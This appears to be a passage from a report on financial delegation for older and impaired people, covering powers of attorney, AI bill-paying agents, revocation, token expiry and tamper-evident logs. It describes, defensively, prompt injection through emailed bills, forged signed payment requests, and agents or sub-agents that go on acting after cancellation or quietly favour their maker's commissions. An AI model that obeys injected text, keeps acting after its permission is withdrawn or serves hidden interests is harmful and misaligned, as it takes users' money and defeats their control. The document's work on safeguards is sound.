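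Financial behaviour can give some early warning of dementia. In a 2021 study of American Medicare patients who lived alone, Nicholas and colleagues found that those who later developed dementia were already missing more payments six years before diagnosis, but the rates were 7.7% for them and 7.3% for those who did not develop it. A difference that small is informative across thousands of people, but one woman's late credit card bill is almost no evidence that she is developing dementia.

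Even a much better detector would mostly flag healthy people if few users were impaired. Suppose 10,000 people use an AI agent and 200 of them are impaired. A detector that catches 90% of the impaired users and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 would flag 180 impaired people and 490 healthy ones, so 73% of the people it flagged would be healthy.

Wrongly flagging someone as impaired could harm them. If David breaks his wrist on holiday in Spain, he might type slowly with his left hand, at odd hours, on a borrowed phone. When he tells his AI agent to pay a £1,500 hospital deposit, the system might classify him as impaired and hold the payment. He couldn't fix this just by saying that he is fine, because an impaired person might say the same.

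A flag should therefore have small, short-lived consequences. The AI agent could ask for a second approval of large or irreversible actions and handle everything else as usual. The system should tell David at once that it has flagged him and why, and he should be able to reach a person who can lift the restriction that day. His instruction to pause the agent's payments should always take effect immediately, because obeying that request from a confused person is generally safer than ignoring it from a healthy one. Requests to remove a protection, such as Tom's 48-hour hold, can be delayed.

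### What older people and carers want

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked older Americans how they would feel about an AI agent that helped with failing memory. They interviewed 16 people who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs of a person with memory problems and a relative who cared for them. Most came from senior centres in poorer areas. The researchers showed participants illustrated stories and asked whether the agent had behaved acceptably. In one story, the agent told a woman she had been giving her niece an unusual amount of money. In another, it reported a man's overspending to his wife.

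Healthy participants mostly wanted to control the agent themselves and have it work quietly in the background, which the researchers call "unremarkable". A 74-year-old woman didn't want help with her finances because she liked to check her bank account almost every day. Some participants worried that adopting such a tool would make dementia more likely.

People with memory problems wanted the agent to be "remarkable", meaning that it would take an open and active part in decisions about them. They hoped it would speak up for their wishes when they no longer could, and one 70-year-old woman thought her legal paperwork should include it. Another participant imagined two family meetings, one where relatives would settle their differences and another where they would discuss their plans with the agent.

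The carers wanted control for themselves because they felt ultimately responsible. One 20-year-old looking after his mother was happy to talk things over with the agent but wanted to make the final choice. One husband disagreed and thought a sufficiently intelligent agent should share in the decisions.

Margaret may want the AI agent to uphold her choices over David's objections, while David may want to be able to overrule it. The law on attorneys is a better guide here than giving control to whoever is healthier. David's authority comes from his mother and he has to use it for her, so her recorded wishes should bind the agent even when he instructs it. He also needs a way to correct the agent when it gets her wishes wrong.

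Participants tended to assume that an AI agent would have no ulterior motives, unlike a son who might want to inherit the house. An agent can't inherit the house, but its maker may earn money from what it recommends. The participants' trust is a reason to regulate advocacy by AI agents strictly, because people who believe an adviser is neutral are less likely to check whether it is.

The study also showed a timing problem. An agent can represent Margaret's wishes only if it has had years to learn them, but healthy people resisted having one. Chang and colleagues suggest that people adopt such tools earlier in life for everyday chores. This would help the agent learn, but it would mean storing decades of intimate records. A short written statement of Margaret's wishes, which she could revise every year, would record much of what matters while storing far less about her.

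These participants were all responding to stories, not to a working agent with access to their money. They also classified themselves as healthy or declining, and some who chose healthy reported memory problems in a later questionnaire. The contrast between the groups is plausible, but 25 interviews cannot establish how common each view is.

### Healthy users who cannot keep up

A user with full capacity may also be unable to supervise an AI agent effectively. Suppose David asks one to renegotiate all his household contracts. In 20 minutes it reads 400 pages of terms and exchanges messages with 12 suppliers. At two minutes a page, David would need more than 13 hours to read the terms alone. He might approve the result, but he would mostly be guessing that the agent had done well.

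He can no more catch mistakes in time than his mother can, so a permission system cannot rely on him to do so. Yet the draft would class him as "normal" throughout, because he is present, coherent and reachable. Bucci and colleagues do warn of approval fatigue, but their five states describe the user's condition, and his difficulty comes from the speed and volume of the agent's work.

David can still stop the AI agent, ask it to explain a contract, get a second opinion, and choose a different product next month. Margaret may eventually be unable to do these things. Nobody needs to make decisions for David, and it would be insulting to treat him as impaired because he can't read 400 pages in 20 minutes. People have long relied on surgeons and accountants whose work they could not check. The law responded by imposing duties on these professionals and requiring them to be qualified, without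 doubting their clients' capacity.

David and Margaret should therefore have different remedies. David needs an AI agent that pauses before it signs anything lasting, tells him in a few lines what he would gain and lose, and prefers contracts he can cancel. Being able to stop the agent does little for him if it has already committed him to 12 two-year contracts. In late dementia, Margaret will need a person with legal duties to supervise the agent for her, because a better summary won't help her, however slowly the agent goes.

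### Margaret's gift to the lifeboats

Suppose Margaret, who has given a lifeboat charity £10 a month for years, asks her AI agent to send it £3,000, a quarter of her savings. She has asked the agent four times this week what day it is, and the system has already classed her as impaired.

Under the draft's rule, the gift waits until she regains capacity. That might take a few days with a broken wrist or a fever, but dementia does not get better. The delay would become a permanent refusal, even though nobody had assessed whether she could make this decision.

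The law would require someone to talk to her about the gift itself and find out whether she knows roughly how much she has, that she may need the money for care, and that she can't expect to get it back. If she does, and explains that the lifeboats once saved her brother and she would rather help them now than leave them something in her will, she may well have capacity, even if she doesn't know that it is Tuesday. David may think the gift foolish, but he has no right to stop it. Because he may inherit the money, he shouldn't assess her himself, and her doctor or a social worker would be a better choice.

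The lifeboat charity can wait a week for £3,000, so it is reasonable to hold the payment while someone visits her. If the visitor finds that she can't weigh what she would be giving up, the £3,000 gift does not go ahead on her instruction. David could not simply make it for her either, because an attorney should ask the Court of Protection before giving away that much. The £10 monthly gift could continue, since she chose it while she was well and can still afford it.

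## Revocation

Holding one gift for a week does not end any delegate's permission. If Margaret stops trusting a delegate, whether her son or a piece of software, she has to withdraw that delegate's permission, which lawyers and programmers both call revocation. But banks and computer programs may keep accepting a permission until they receive notice that it has ended.

### How a power of attorney ends

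Under section 110 of the American Uniform Act, a power of attorney ends when the account holder revokes it or dies, when the document says it ends, or when its purpose is complete. A power to sell her car, for example, ends with the sale. A power of attorney also ends if the attorney dies, resigns or loses mental capacity and the document names no successor.

A power of attorney doesn't expire with age unless it sets an end date. A new power doesn't cancel an old one unless the new document says so. NCCUSL wanted people who already have a general attorney to be able to appoint a second person for a single job, such as signing the papers for a house sale in another state, without accidentally dismissing the first. But people who think they have replaced an attorney may still have two. In England, according to Solicitors Journal's *Change your mind, change your power*, making a new lasting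 power is a fairly clear sign of an intention to revoke the old one, though a separate deed is safer.

Divorce usually ends a spouse's authority. Under the Uniform Act, the authority ends when either spouse files for divorce, because a departing spouse may be tempted to take the other's property. In England, it ends at the divorce itself unless the document allows it to continue, according to the UK government's *When a lasting power of attorney ends*. An English attorney for financial affairs also loses authority if they go bankrupt.

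### Why telling the attorney is not enough

Suppose Margaret lived in New Hampshire, which has enacted the Uniform Act. On Monday she tells David that he is no longer her attorney. On Tuesday he shows her bank his copy of the power of attorney and withdraws $2,000. If the clerk hasn't heard about the dismissal, the withdrawal binds Margaret. *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* (New Hampshire General Court, 2017) protects anyone who "without actual knowledge of the termination, acts in good faith". Margaret can sue David, who knew, but she can't make the bank repay her.

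The same rule protects honest attorneys. If Margaret dies on Friday night and David pays her gas bill on Saturday morning, before the hospital tells him, the payment is valid and binds whoever inherits her money.

Taking the document back from David wouldn't help much, because the Uniform Act generally gives a photocopy the same effect as the original. Margaret has to tell every bank that might hold a copy. Even a letter to a bank's head office may not be enough, because the Act's test is whether the employee handling the transaction knew of the revocation. New York is stricter with banks. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1511* shows that a bank there is treated as knowing of a revocation once it has received written notice and had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. That rule is fairer, because only the bank can pass the notice on to its clerks.

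In England, people who revoke a lasting power of attorney notify a central office, the OPG. According to *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, another UK government guide, Margaret would sign a deed of revocation in front of a witness and send it to the OPG with the original document. She could also sign a partial deed to remove one attorney and keep the others, but to add an attorney she would have to end the power and make a new one.

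*The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian* (2007), a set of regulations, requires the Public Guardian to recall the original and any official copies of a registered document when a change must be noted on it. This doesn't cover photocopies held by banks. English law broadly protects attorneys and others who didn't know that a power had ended, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). Some people still hold an enduring power, the document that lasting powers replaced. The government's *Use or cancel an enduring power of attorney* says that anyone cancelling an unregistered one must tell the attorneys and any relevant banks. Margaret would be wise to do the same if she cancels a lasting power.

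### When Margaret can no longer revoke

Margaret can revoke her lasting power of attorney only while she has the capacity to make that decision. Once she loses that capacity, the Court of Protection can revoke it under section 22 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The court must find that someone used fraud or undue pressure to get her to make the power, or that an attorney has acted, or proposes to act, outside his authority or against her best interests. If David and his sister are both attorneys, the court can remove David and leave his sister in place.

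The Public Guardian can investigate but has to ask the Court of Protection to revoke a power of attorney. The court's *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* sets out the Public Guardian's functions, which include keeping the register of powers and sending official visitors to see attorneys. The Public Guardian brought the application in the same court's *Public Guardian v DH* (2014), a case about revoking a lasting power of attorney.

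Under the Uniform Act, a much longer list of people can ask a court to review an attorney's conduct, including the account holder's spouse, parents, children, likely heirs and carer, and even a bank that someone has asked to accept the power. The court must dismiss the case if Margaret asks it to, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power herself, so relatives who dislike David can't use the court to overrule her while she has that capacity. If a court appoints a guardian to manage her money, David keeps his authority unless the court decides otherwise, but he must answer to the guardian as well as to Margaret.

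### The effort of withdrawing each arrangement

| Arrangement | What Margaret has to do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carers' card | Cancel the card with her bank | A purchase already under way may go through |
| View-only login | Remove the helper | He keeps whatever he has copied |
| Third-party mandate | Tell the bank that holds it | A mandate at another bank continues |
| Lasting power of attorney | Sign a witnessed deed, send it to the OPG with the original, and tell the attorney and every bank | A bank that hasn't heard may still accept it |
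| Shared password | Change it and give the new one to the helpers she wants to keep | She may forget it herself |

Apart from the shared password, the arrangements that give a helper the most power take the most work to end. If David is stealing, that work delays Margaret in stopping him. But it also protects her if a new friend pressures her to dismiss an honest son. It would be better to let her pause any delegate's access within a minute, and to require witnesses and paperwork only to end it permanently.

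### Token expiry, cancellation lists and checks at payment

An AI agent's access can end without a deed or a letter if its token expires. If the token lasts an hour and Margaret changes her mind at a random moment, she waits half an hour on average and an hour at most. A five-minute token cuts the average wait to two and a half minutes, but the agent needs 288 of them a day. Software usually renews tokens automatically, so expiry protects her only if the service that issues new ones has a record that she has withdrawn permission.

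Automatic renewal can also keep a permission active after the job is done. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution" and point out that renewing a credential doesn't renew the task it was issued for. An AI agent that Margaret authorised to buy one kettle could still hold a working token months after the kettle arrived. Section 110 ends a human attorney's power when its purpose is complete, but no such rule applies to a token unless somebody writes one.

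A provider can end access sooner by keeping and checking a list of cancelled tokens, or the company that issued the token can send a cancellation signal to every provider that accepts it. Both methods work only once the provider's system has received word of the cancellation. Many systems save time by using a local copy of the list, and a copy that refreshes every 15 minutes may be 15 minutes out of date. Until it refreshes, the system may accept a cancelled token, just as a clerk who hasn't heard that David is no longer an attorney may still accept his authority.

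Checking the permission at each payment, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, also catches a cancellation that arrives after the AI agent has signed in. Bucci and colleagues point out that a payment request and a cancellation can still be on their way to the bank at the same time, and the payment request may arrive first. The bank can process them promptly and in a definite order, but it can't apply a cancellation before receiving it.

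The bank also needs a rule for when its cancellation list is unavailable. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing by default, with exceptions designed in advance for cases where a refusal would do more harm. For Margaret, the bank might still pay a gas bill of the usual size but refuse any payment to a new account.

Once Margaret's cancellation reaches the bank, the bank can automatically check for it before every payment, so it should bear the loss from any payment an AI agent starts afterwards.

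### What a cancelled token leaves behind

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent methods, explains that how much revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has gone. Cancelling a token stops an AI agent from fetching Margaret's next bank statement, but it doesn't delete the statements the agent has already copied. If the agent has submitted a payment, somebody also has to ask the bank to cancel it. If the agent has emailed her statements to an energy supplier, nobody can take them back.

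If the AI agent sends a £92 gas payment and gets no reply, revoking its permission stops it from trying again, but Margaret still has to find out whether the payment went through. Some services can cancel a request, some can recognise a duplicate, and some can report what happened. Zhou and Zhang suggest basing the recovery rules for each service on which of these it can do.

Duplicate payments are harder to catch with AI agents than with older software. When a payment isn't confirmed, an ordinary program retries it with the same reference number, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. An AI agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the amount into two payments of £46, which won't carry the original reference number.

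An AI agent may also have passed part of its task to a sub-agent, another program with a token of its own. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that deal with parts of this problem:

- MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on a permission when the user withdraws it, so Margaret doesn't have to find each one.
- VERA removes a single link in a chain of delegation. If Margaret and David both use the same tariff-comparing program, it loses her authority and keeps his.
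- SAGA checks whether a token is still valid and limits how many requests an agent can make.
- ceLLMate intercepts the requests that an AI agent's browser sends, and its rules can take account of what has happened so far.

None of these necessarily stops a payment already queued at the bank. A browser filter, for instance, can't block a request the browser has already sent.

### How to tell that everything has stopped

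*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls complete stopping "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original permission, here Margaret's, that gives the AI agent and its sub-agents their authority. Stopping is complete when every provider on an agreed list refuses new actions that depend on the root, and the system has accounted for every relevant action that a provider accepted before it began refusing. This definition doesn't require anyone to undo earlier payments, and it lets a program continue working for somebody else.

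Their method works like this:

1. A central record retires Margaret's permission. From then on, nobody can issue a new token or appoint a new sub-agent under it. Existing tokens may still work for the moment.
2. Each provider installs a "fence", a check at the last point where it can still refuse an action. Behind the fence, it rejects anything that relies on the retired permission.
3. Each provider reports what it accepted before the fence and what is still open.
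4. The system matches every task that one program handed to another with a record that the task arrived, expired or met a refusal. Without this step, two providers could both truthfully report that they had nothing left to do while a payment request was travelling between them.
5. A separate program combines the reports and gives one of three verdicts. Either everything has stopped, or something is still live, or the evidence is incomplete. Silence never counts as proof of stopping.

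An AI agent can appear to have stopped completely while some of its work continues. It may reply that it has cancelled the task, or its program may close, while a sub-agent is still running elsewhere. MCP and A2A, two standards that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that all the work has ended. Zhu and Wang cite earlier tests of agent software in which tasks continued after cancellation.

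Zhu and Wang tested their own software on 17 cases, using harmless records in place of real payments. In two cases the controller only sent a cancellation, and the worker program's scheduled action went through even though the program had acknowledged the cancellation. Retiring the permission centrally, without a fence, also failed to stop the action in the one case tested. With both the central record and the fence, the provider refused the action in both cases tested. It also refused after a restart, and when a second program was working from an out-of-date copy of the records. All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

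These tests are good evidence for the fence because the same action was already scheduled in each version and only the response to it differed. They don't measure how often late payments happen in practice, and no real bank took part. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of providers. If a provider can't report its activity, the verdict may stay incomplete indefinitely. That would frustrate Margaret, but it is better than an app that displays "stopped" without confirmation.

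### Margaret withdraws at 09:00

Suppose Margaret withdraws her permission at 09:00, but her AI agent's token lasts until 09:45. The agent plans to pay the electricity company £10 at 09:10, and it has already queued a £92 gas payment at the bank for 09:30. It has also given a sub-agent a token that lasts until 11:00, and the sub-agent will pay a £48 electricity bill at 10:00.

| What the bank does | £10 at 09:10 | £92 at 09:30 | £48 at 10:00 | Total paid |
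|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for tokens to expire | Paid | Paid | Paid | £150 |
| Cancels the AI agent's token | Refused | Paid | Paid | £140 |
| Cancels that token and every token that depends on it | Refused | Paid | Refused | £92 |
| Checks Margaret's permission just before any money leaves | Refused | Refused | Refused | £0 |

The gas payment still goes through under two kinds of cancellation because the bank accepted the order before 09:00 and doesn't check the token again. Only a check at the moment of payment would stop it. If a bank checks only at login, the results are no better than those in the first row, and may be worse if a session can outlast the token.

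Margaret could instead tell the AI agent to stop. This might prevent all three payments if the agent works properly, but it might prevent none if a criminal has taken control of the agent through prompt injection. The bank therefore needs to receive the cancellation directly from her.

Even the last design has a short delay. If Margaret's cancellation takes two minutes to reach the bank's payment system, a payment at 09:01 still goes out. Under Zhu and Wang's method, the bank would report it as accepted before the fence, so she would at least know about it. If the sub-agent were using a card from another company, that company would need its own fence.

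### Bills that still fall due

Margaret still owes her energy companies £150, even though the last row of the table looks like a complete success. The consequences could come faster for others, such as Tom, the account holder with bipolar disorder. If he dismisses the AI agent that pays his rent and orders his repeat prescription, he could be in arrears and out of medicine within a week.

Suspension reduces this risk because Tom can reverse it without setting everything up again. After he pauses the AI agent, the bank could show him the regular bills due in the next month and offer to pay them by standing order, without the agent, until he chooses another delegate.

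A power of attorney can name a successor, who takes over when the first attorney stops. Under the Uniform Act, a successor normally gets the same authority as the original attorney but can't act until every earlier attorney has stopped serving. NCCUSL generally prefers this to appointing several attorneys at once, because they may fight over the account holder's money. It also suggests considering whether the successor should have every power. A woman might let her husband, but not her son, make gifts from her savings.

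Under the Uniform Act, an attorney who resigns must tell the account holder. If she has lost capacity, he must also tell any guardian, fellow attorney or successor. If there are none, he must tell her carer, another person concerned for her welfare, or a public agency that can protect her. A company that withdraws an AI agent should have a similar duty to warn its users and anyone they have named to take over.

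When one AI agent replaces another, the main danger is that both pay the same bill or neither does. The bank can avoid this by making one delegate responsible for each bill and switching delegates in a single step. Zhu and Wang similarly require that when work continues under a different permission, the system must switch the permission in one step without widening the task.

The list of unpaid bills should come from the bank, because a faulty AI agent may have left some out. The new agent shouldn't automatically inherit the old one's notes. If Margaret dismissed the old agent after a prompt injection attack, the notes might still contain the criminal's instruction.

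### Margaret tells the bank to stop David

Suppose Margaret's dementia has worsened, and David now manages her money under a lasting power of attorney, with an AI agent to pay the bills. She rings the bank and says, "David is stealing from me. Stop him." Last month she said the same about the window cleaner, who had done nothing wrong.

The call doesn't revoke the power. To revoke it, she would have to sign a deed and have the capacity to decide to dismiss David. But the bank shouldn't ignore her just because she was wrong about the window cleaner. It could suspend payments by David and his AI agent, keep paying her regular bills itself, and report the call to the OPG. David's sister could buy the groceries with a carers' card.

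If Margaret has the capacity to dismiss David, she can do so for a bad reason or for none. If she lacks it, the Court of Protection has to decide. Suspending David's access would stop him from taking more if he is dishonest, but would delay him and probably hurt his feelings if he is honest. If the bank suspends him again each time she makes the same accusation, he can no longer help her, so somebody has to investigate her first call properly.

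A fraudster could also be coaching Margaret to make the call, because David approves her large payments to new accounts. The suspension should therefore stop him from spending her money but still let him approve or refuse those large payments, such as a £2,000 transfer to a stranger.

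## Records, review and the detection of abuse

Whoever investigates Margaret's complaint will want to know what David has spent and why. He can show them only if he kept records. Some delegates are legally required to submit accounts every year, while others may never show anyone a receipt.

### Who has to show their accounts

Nobody routinely collects attorneys' records in England and Wales. The UK government's *Attorney records and duties* tells attorneys to record important decisions, such as selling a house, along with whose advice they took and who disagreed. They can leave out small everyday decisions, but should keep track of the account holder's assets, income and spending. The Office of the Public Guardian can check these records, but it generally investigates after somebody raises a concern. According to its *How to be a property and finances attorney*, that person might be a fellow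 attorney or a relative.

Americans who act under a power of attorney have a similar arrangement. The West Virginia Legislature's *Agent's duties*, that state's version of section 114 of the Uniform Act, requires an attorney to record every receipt and payment. Unless the power of attorney says otherwise, he has to disclose these records only if a court orders it or if he is asked by the account holder, a guardian or someone else with legal responsibility for her affairs, a government agency that protects her welfare or, after her death, whoever handles her estate. He then has 30 days to produce the records or explain in writing why he needs another 30. A worried daughter who has none of these roles would have to persuade someone who does to ask, or go to court.

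A practical reason for asking so little of attorneys is that the OPG has 10.6 million powers of attorney on its register and could not read a yearly report on each. But the arrangement depends heavily on the account holder asking questions, so it is weakest once she can no longer ask them.

Court-appointed deputies must report every year. The OPG had 64,456 deputyships to supervise in March 2026. In the previous year, deputies' reports arrived an average of 31 working days after the period they covered, and the office took another 22 working days to review them, against a target of 15. If a deputy stole money in the first week of his reporting year, more than 14 months could pass before an official read that year's report, which the deputy would have written himself. The OPG therefore sends visitors to see some account holders and the people acting for them, but it commissioned 10,647 visits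 in 2025–26, down from 12,388 the year before.

In the United States, the Social Security Administration appoints a representative payee, often a relative, to receive and spend benefits for someone who can't manage them. A power of attorney doesn't give a person this role. Many payees fill in a yearly form showing how much they spent on food and housing, how much on other needs, and how much they saved.

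A 2018 law exempted spouses from the form, along with parents who live with the child or disabled adult whose benefits they manage. These payees still have to keep records and produce them on request. The exemption spares millions of families some paperwork, and a National Academies committee had already concluded in 2007 that the form was a poor way to detect misuse, since a dishonest payee can easily write down plausible figures. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency was still struggling to monitor payees.

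The same law strengthened visits by paying disability rights organisations in every state to inspect payees, examine their financial records and interview the people whose money they manage. A scandal in Atalissa, Iowa, prompted these visits. A company there called Henry's Turkey Service employed men with intellectual disabilities and was also their representative payee. It kept most of their wages and benefits and housed them in a run-down former school. The state closed the building in 2009, after the sister of one of the men raised the alarm.

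### Keeping the money apart

An attorney in England must keep the account holder's money separate from his own, unless they already share a bank account. A similar rule applies to American payees, except some parents and spouses who live with the beneficiary.

The rule against mixing money makes honest accounting possible. Suppose David moves £180 a week from Margaret's account into his own and buys food for both households in one trip. After a year he has received £9,360 of her money. He may have spent all of it on her, but his bank statement shows only supermarket totals, and neither he nor an investigator can work out whose food was whose. If he had used a carers' card for her shopping and his own card for his, the bank's records would have largely separated her spending from his.

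An AI agent that pays bills for both David and Margaret can mix up their money in the same way. It should have a separate credential for each of them, so that it can't pay from the wrong account even if it mistakes one person's gas bill for the other's. A company that holds money for many customers should likewise keep each customer's balance separate.

### What British investigations find

People raised 13,183 concerns with the OPG in 2025–26, 17% more than the year before. The office accepted 3,645 of them for investigation and directed the rest to other services. It closed 2,982 investigations during the year. Of these, 13% led to action in the Court of Protection and 5% ended in another remedy, such as asking the attorney for a fresh set of accounts a few months later. The remaining 82% needed no further action.

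That 82% combines cases where the investigation solved the problem with cases where the office found no evidence of one, so it doesn't mean that four out of five complaints were false. In one example, a care home was about to evict a woman because her attorneys hadn't paid the fees or supplied financial information. The attorneys had taken no money for themselves. They had been arguing over whether to sell her house and felt overwhelmed by the decision. With some help, they agreed to defer the payment.

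In another case, a local authority suspected that attorneys were neglecting the account holder and making large gifts with her money. The attorneys gave the OPG no accounts, so it obtained records from the financial institutions and found that she was in debt. It also found evidence of neglect that had led to serious injuries. The Court of Protection cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a deputy. The institutions' records were valuable because the attorneys couldn't withhold or rewrite them.

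Investigations took an average of 198 working days in 2025–26, compared with 138 the year before and a target of 70. The OPG has hired more investigators and is testing AI tools to reduce their paperwork.

The Office of the Public Guardian also has limited powers, according to its *Investigations at OPG* (2026). It can't investigate if the account holder has mental capacity or has died, or if the attorney has already given up the role. It can't recover money or prosecute anyone, so it has to take serious cases to the court or the police. It doesn't normally report its progress to the person who raised the concern, unless that person has a professional safeguarding role.

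### What American banks report

American banks and money transfer companies must send a confidential report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect certain financial crimes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Issues Analysis of Increasing Elder Financial Exploitation* (2024) describes FinCEN's study of 155,415 reports about older customers, filed in the year to June 2023 and involving about $27 billion. According to FinCEN, around 20% described theft by a trusted person, most often an adult child. The rest mainly described scams by strangers.

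*Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of a random sample of 1,051 reports filed between 2013 and 2017, found much larger losses when the victim knew the culprit. In FinCEN's later figures, strangers are responsible for the larger amounts.

| Amount per case | Known or trusted person | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 2013–17 | $50,200 | $17,000 |
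| Median loss, 2013–17 | $23,200 | $8,500 |
| Average suspicious amount, 2022–23 | $98,863 | $129,483 |
| Median suspicious amount, 2022–23 | $23,762 | $33,499 |

The earlier averages count money that victims lost, while FinCEN's amounts can include thefts that failed. The mix of companies filing reports also changed. Money transfer companies, which mostly see scams by strangers, filed 58% of the reports in 2017. In 2022–23, banks filed 72%, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2024). Two banks filed a third of the total, so a change in one bank's reporting habits could shift the national figures. Scams may also have become more expensive. The table therefore doesn't show whether Margaret has more to fear from her family or from strangers.

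Legal authority seems to go with large losses. In the earlier study, 7% of reports involved a suspect, such as an attorney or guardian, who had a legal duty to look after the victim's money. The average loss in those cases was $83,600. The average comes from only a few dozen reports, and it doesn't show that attorneys are less honest than other helpers. An attorney can often reach everything a person owns, so a dishonest one can take more than a helper with less access, such as a cleaner.

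The thieves made little effort to hide what they were doing. Consumer Finance Monitor lists cash withdrawals, card purchases, online bill payments and transfers as the usual methods. Yet the activity in the earlier study lasted 120 days on average, 197 when a relative was the suspect and 230 when a joint account was involved. A relative's purchases look much like ordinary household spending, and a joint account makes it hard to tell who spent the money.

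If someone misused a card with a £200 weekly limit that resets every Monday, Margaret could lose up to £6,000, half her savings, over 197 days.

### The cases nobody counts

These figures cover only abuse that somebody noticed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that the 63,500 reports filed in 2017 might represent less than 2% of actual incidents. A survey had found that 5.2% of older people had suffered financial exploitation, and the Bureau applied that rate to the 71 million Americans aged 60 or over. The survey asked only about exploitation by relatives and carers, while the reports also include scams by strangers, so the true share of incidents reported may be lower still.

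Banks generally have to report suspicious payments only when they add up to at least $5,000, although they can report smaller sums. A helper who takes $60 a week would need more than a year and a half to reach that figure. Theft from someone who keeps cash at home may never appear in bank data.

The British figures have the same gap. The 13,183 concerns amount to about one for every 800 registered powers of attorney, but that isn't a rate of abuse. Many people register a power years before anybody uses it, some concerns are about deputies, and a woman with advanced dementia and no other family may have nobody to complain for her. The 17% rise could be due to more abuse, more powers of attorney or the easier complaints form the OPG introduced in October 2025.

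A report also doesn't guarantee that anyone helps the victim. In fewer than a third of the American reports, the bank or transfer company recorded that it had also told a body such as the police or adult protective services. The reports to FinCEN are secret, so the victim's family can't act on them.

The evidence suggests that a record protects the account holder only if someone independent of the delegate reads it and can act on what they find. The men in Atalissa had a payee with a legal duty to account for their money, but they needed an outsider to ask what was happening. In the British neglect case, investigators could get the bank's records and take them to a court.

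### What an AI agent's log should contain

An AI agent can keep far better records than David because software can log every step, including those a person might leave out from tiredness or embarrassment. But many logs omit what an investigator needs. Bucci and Lu argue that, besides the final action, the record must show what authority the program relied on, under what conditions, and where in the chain the decision was made.

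Suppose David manages Margaret's money under a lasting power of attorney and has an AI agent pay her energy bills. A useful entry might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2027-02-03 09:14",
  "authorised_by": "David, as Margaret's attorney",
  "delegate": "bill-paying AI agent, version 5.1",
  "permission": "gas and electricity, 150 GBP a month",
  "requested": "pay 2000 GBP to a new account",
  "source_of_request": "text in an emailed gas bill",
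  "decision": "refused: payee not on the list",
  "outcome": "no money left the account"
}
```

The first lines of the entry identify who is responsible. Bucci and colleagues point out that knowing which AI agent acted is of limited use, because nobody can punish it. An investigator must trace the action to a person or company that can answer for it. If the AI agent hands work to a sub-agent, the entry should name the sub-agent as well. Otherwise the log will show only a properly authorised agent, even though another program, unknown to Margaret's family, did the work.

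The entry also records the decision and the outcome separately. If a system records only its decision to refuse a payment, nobody can tell whether the refusal worked or the money went out by another route.

Most importantly, this entry records a refused payment. A log of successful payments would show only that the AI agent had paid the usual £92 for gas that month. The refused £2,000 payment is the only sign that a criminal has got instructions into Margaret's email. Somebody needs to know about it, because the next attempt may succeed if it is for £140 and uses a payee on her list.

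### Tying the permission to the payment

A complete log can still mislead if an attacker can combine parts of different records. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that put one digital signature on the permissions and another on the request to use them. An attacker took a valid set of permissions and attached a different request. The designers fixed the flaw by using a single signature to cover both.

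Margaret's bank could make the same mistake. She has signed a permission for household bills of up to £150, and her AI agent has signed a request to pay £92 for gas. A thief copies the permission and attaches his own signed request for £140 for "window repairs". The bank's computer finds that both signatures are genuine and that £140 is within the limit, so it pays him. The log then shows a payment Margaret never wanted next to her genuine permission.

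One signature covers both the permission and the £92 request, so if the thief replaces the request, the signature no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. An investigator can also use the signature later to prove which permission the AI agent relied on for that payment.

Like a delegation token, valid signatures don't stop a forged gas bill, but the family would at least know to look for a forged bill rather than a stolen permission.

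### Delegation receipts

A company that runs an AI agent usually controls the agent's log, so it would control the evidence if Margaret later accused it of ignoring her instructions. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a record that the company can't change without being detected. Nelson submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 15 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. Nelson is affiliated with Authproof, whose hosted service uses the method.

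For Margaret, it would work like this:

1. The company shows her the instructions it will give the AI agent, along with the proposed limits and dates.
2. She signs a "delegation receipt" with a secret key, which her phone could hold. The receipt lists what the agent may do, what it must never do and when the permission ends. It also contains a hash of the company's instructions, the same kind of short code that AP2 uses to detect a changed price.
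3. The software sends the receipt to a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. An independent service supplies the time. The agent can't start until the log confirms the entry.
4. Before each action, the software checks that the receipt is genuine, current and broad enough, and that nobody has revoked it. It also checks that the company's instructions still produce the same hash.
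5. The software records each action and each refusal. Every entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters entry 40 breaks the link with entry 41.

The check on instructions addresses a problem that spending limits miss. Suppose the company told its AI agent in January to find Margaret the cheapest electricity, then in June told it to favour suppliers that pay commission. Her £150 limit would allow either. Under Nelson's method, the June instructions would not match the receipt, and the agent would have to stop until she signed again.

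The same check could become a nuisance, because companies also change instructions to fix bugs. If the company did so every week, Margaret would have to sign 52 receipts a year, and she would soon sign them without reading them. The company could avoid this by listing on the receipt only the instructions that affect her interests, but somebody would have to decide which ones do.

Nelson acknowledges that linking the entries doesn't stop someone from deleting the latest ones or showing different versions of the log to different people, so outside monitors have to keep copies for comparison. A hijacked AI agent could also run the checks and ignore the result, so Nelson proposes running it on special hardware and having the operating system block forbidden actions. The existing software is an early prototype that only simulates the hardware check. For payments, Margaret's bank could provide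 much of the same protection by checking the receipt itself.

The receipt also doesn't stop David from signing as his mother if he has her phone and PIN, and the tamper-proof log would then store the forged signature as hers.

### Who reads 3,000 entries a month

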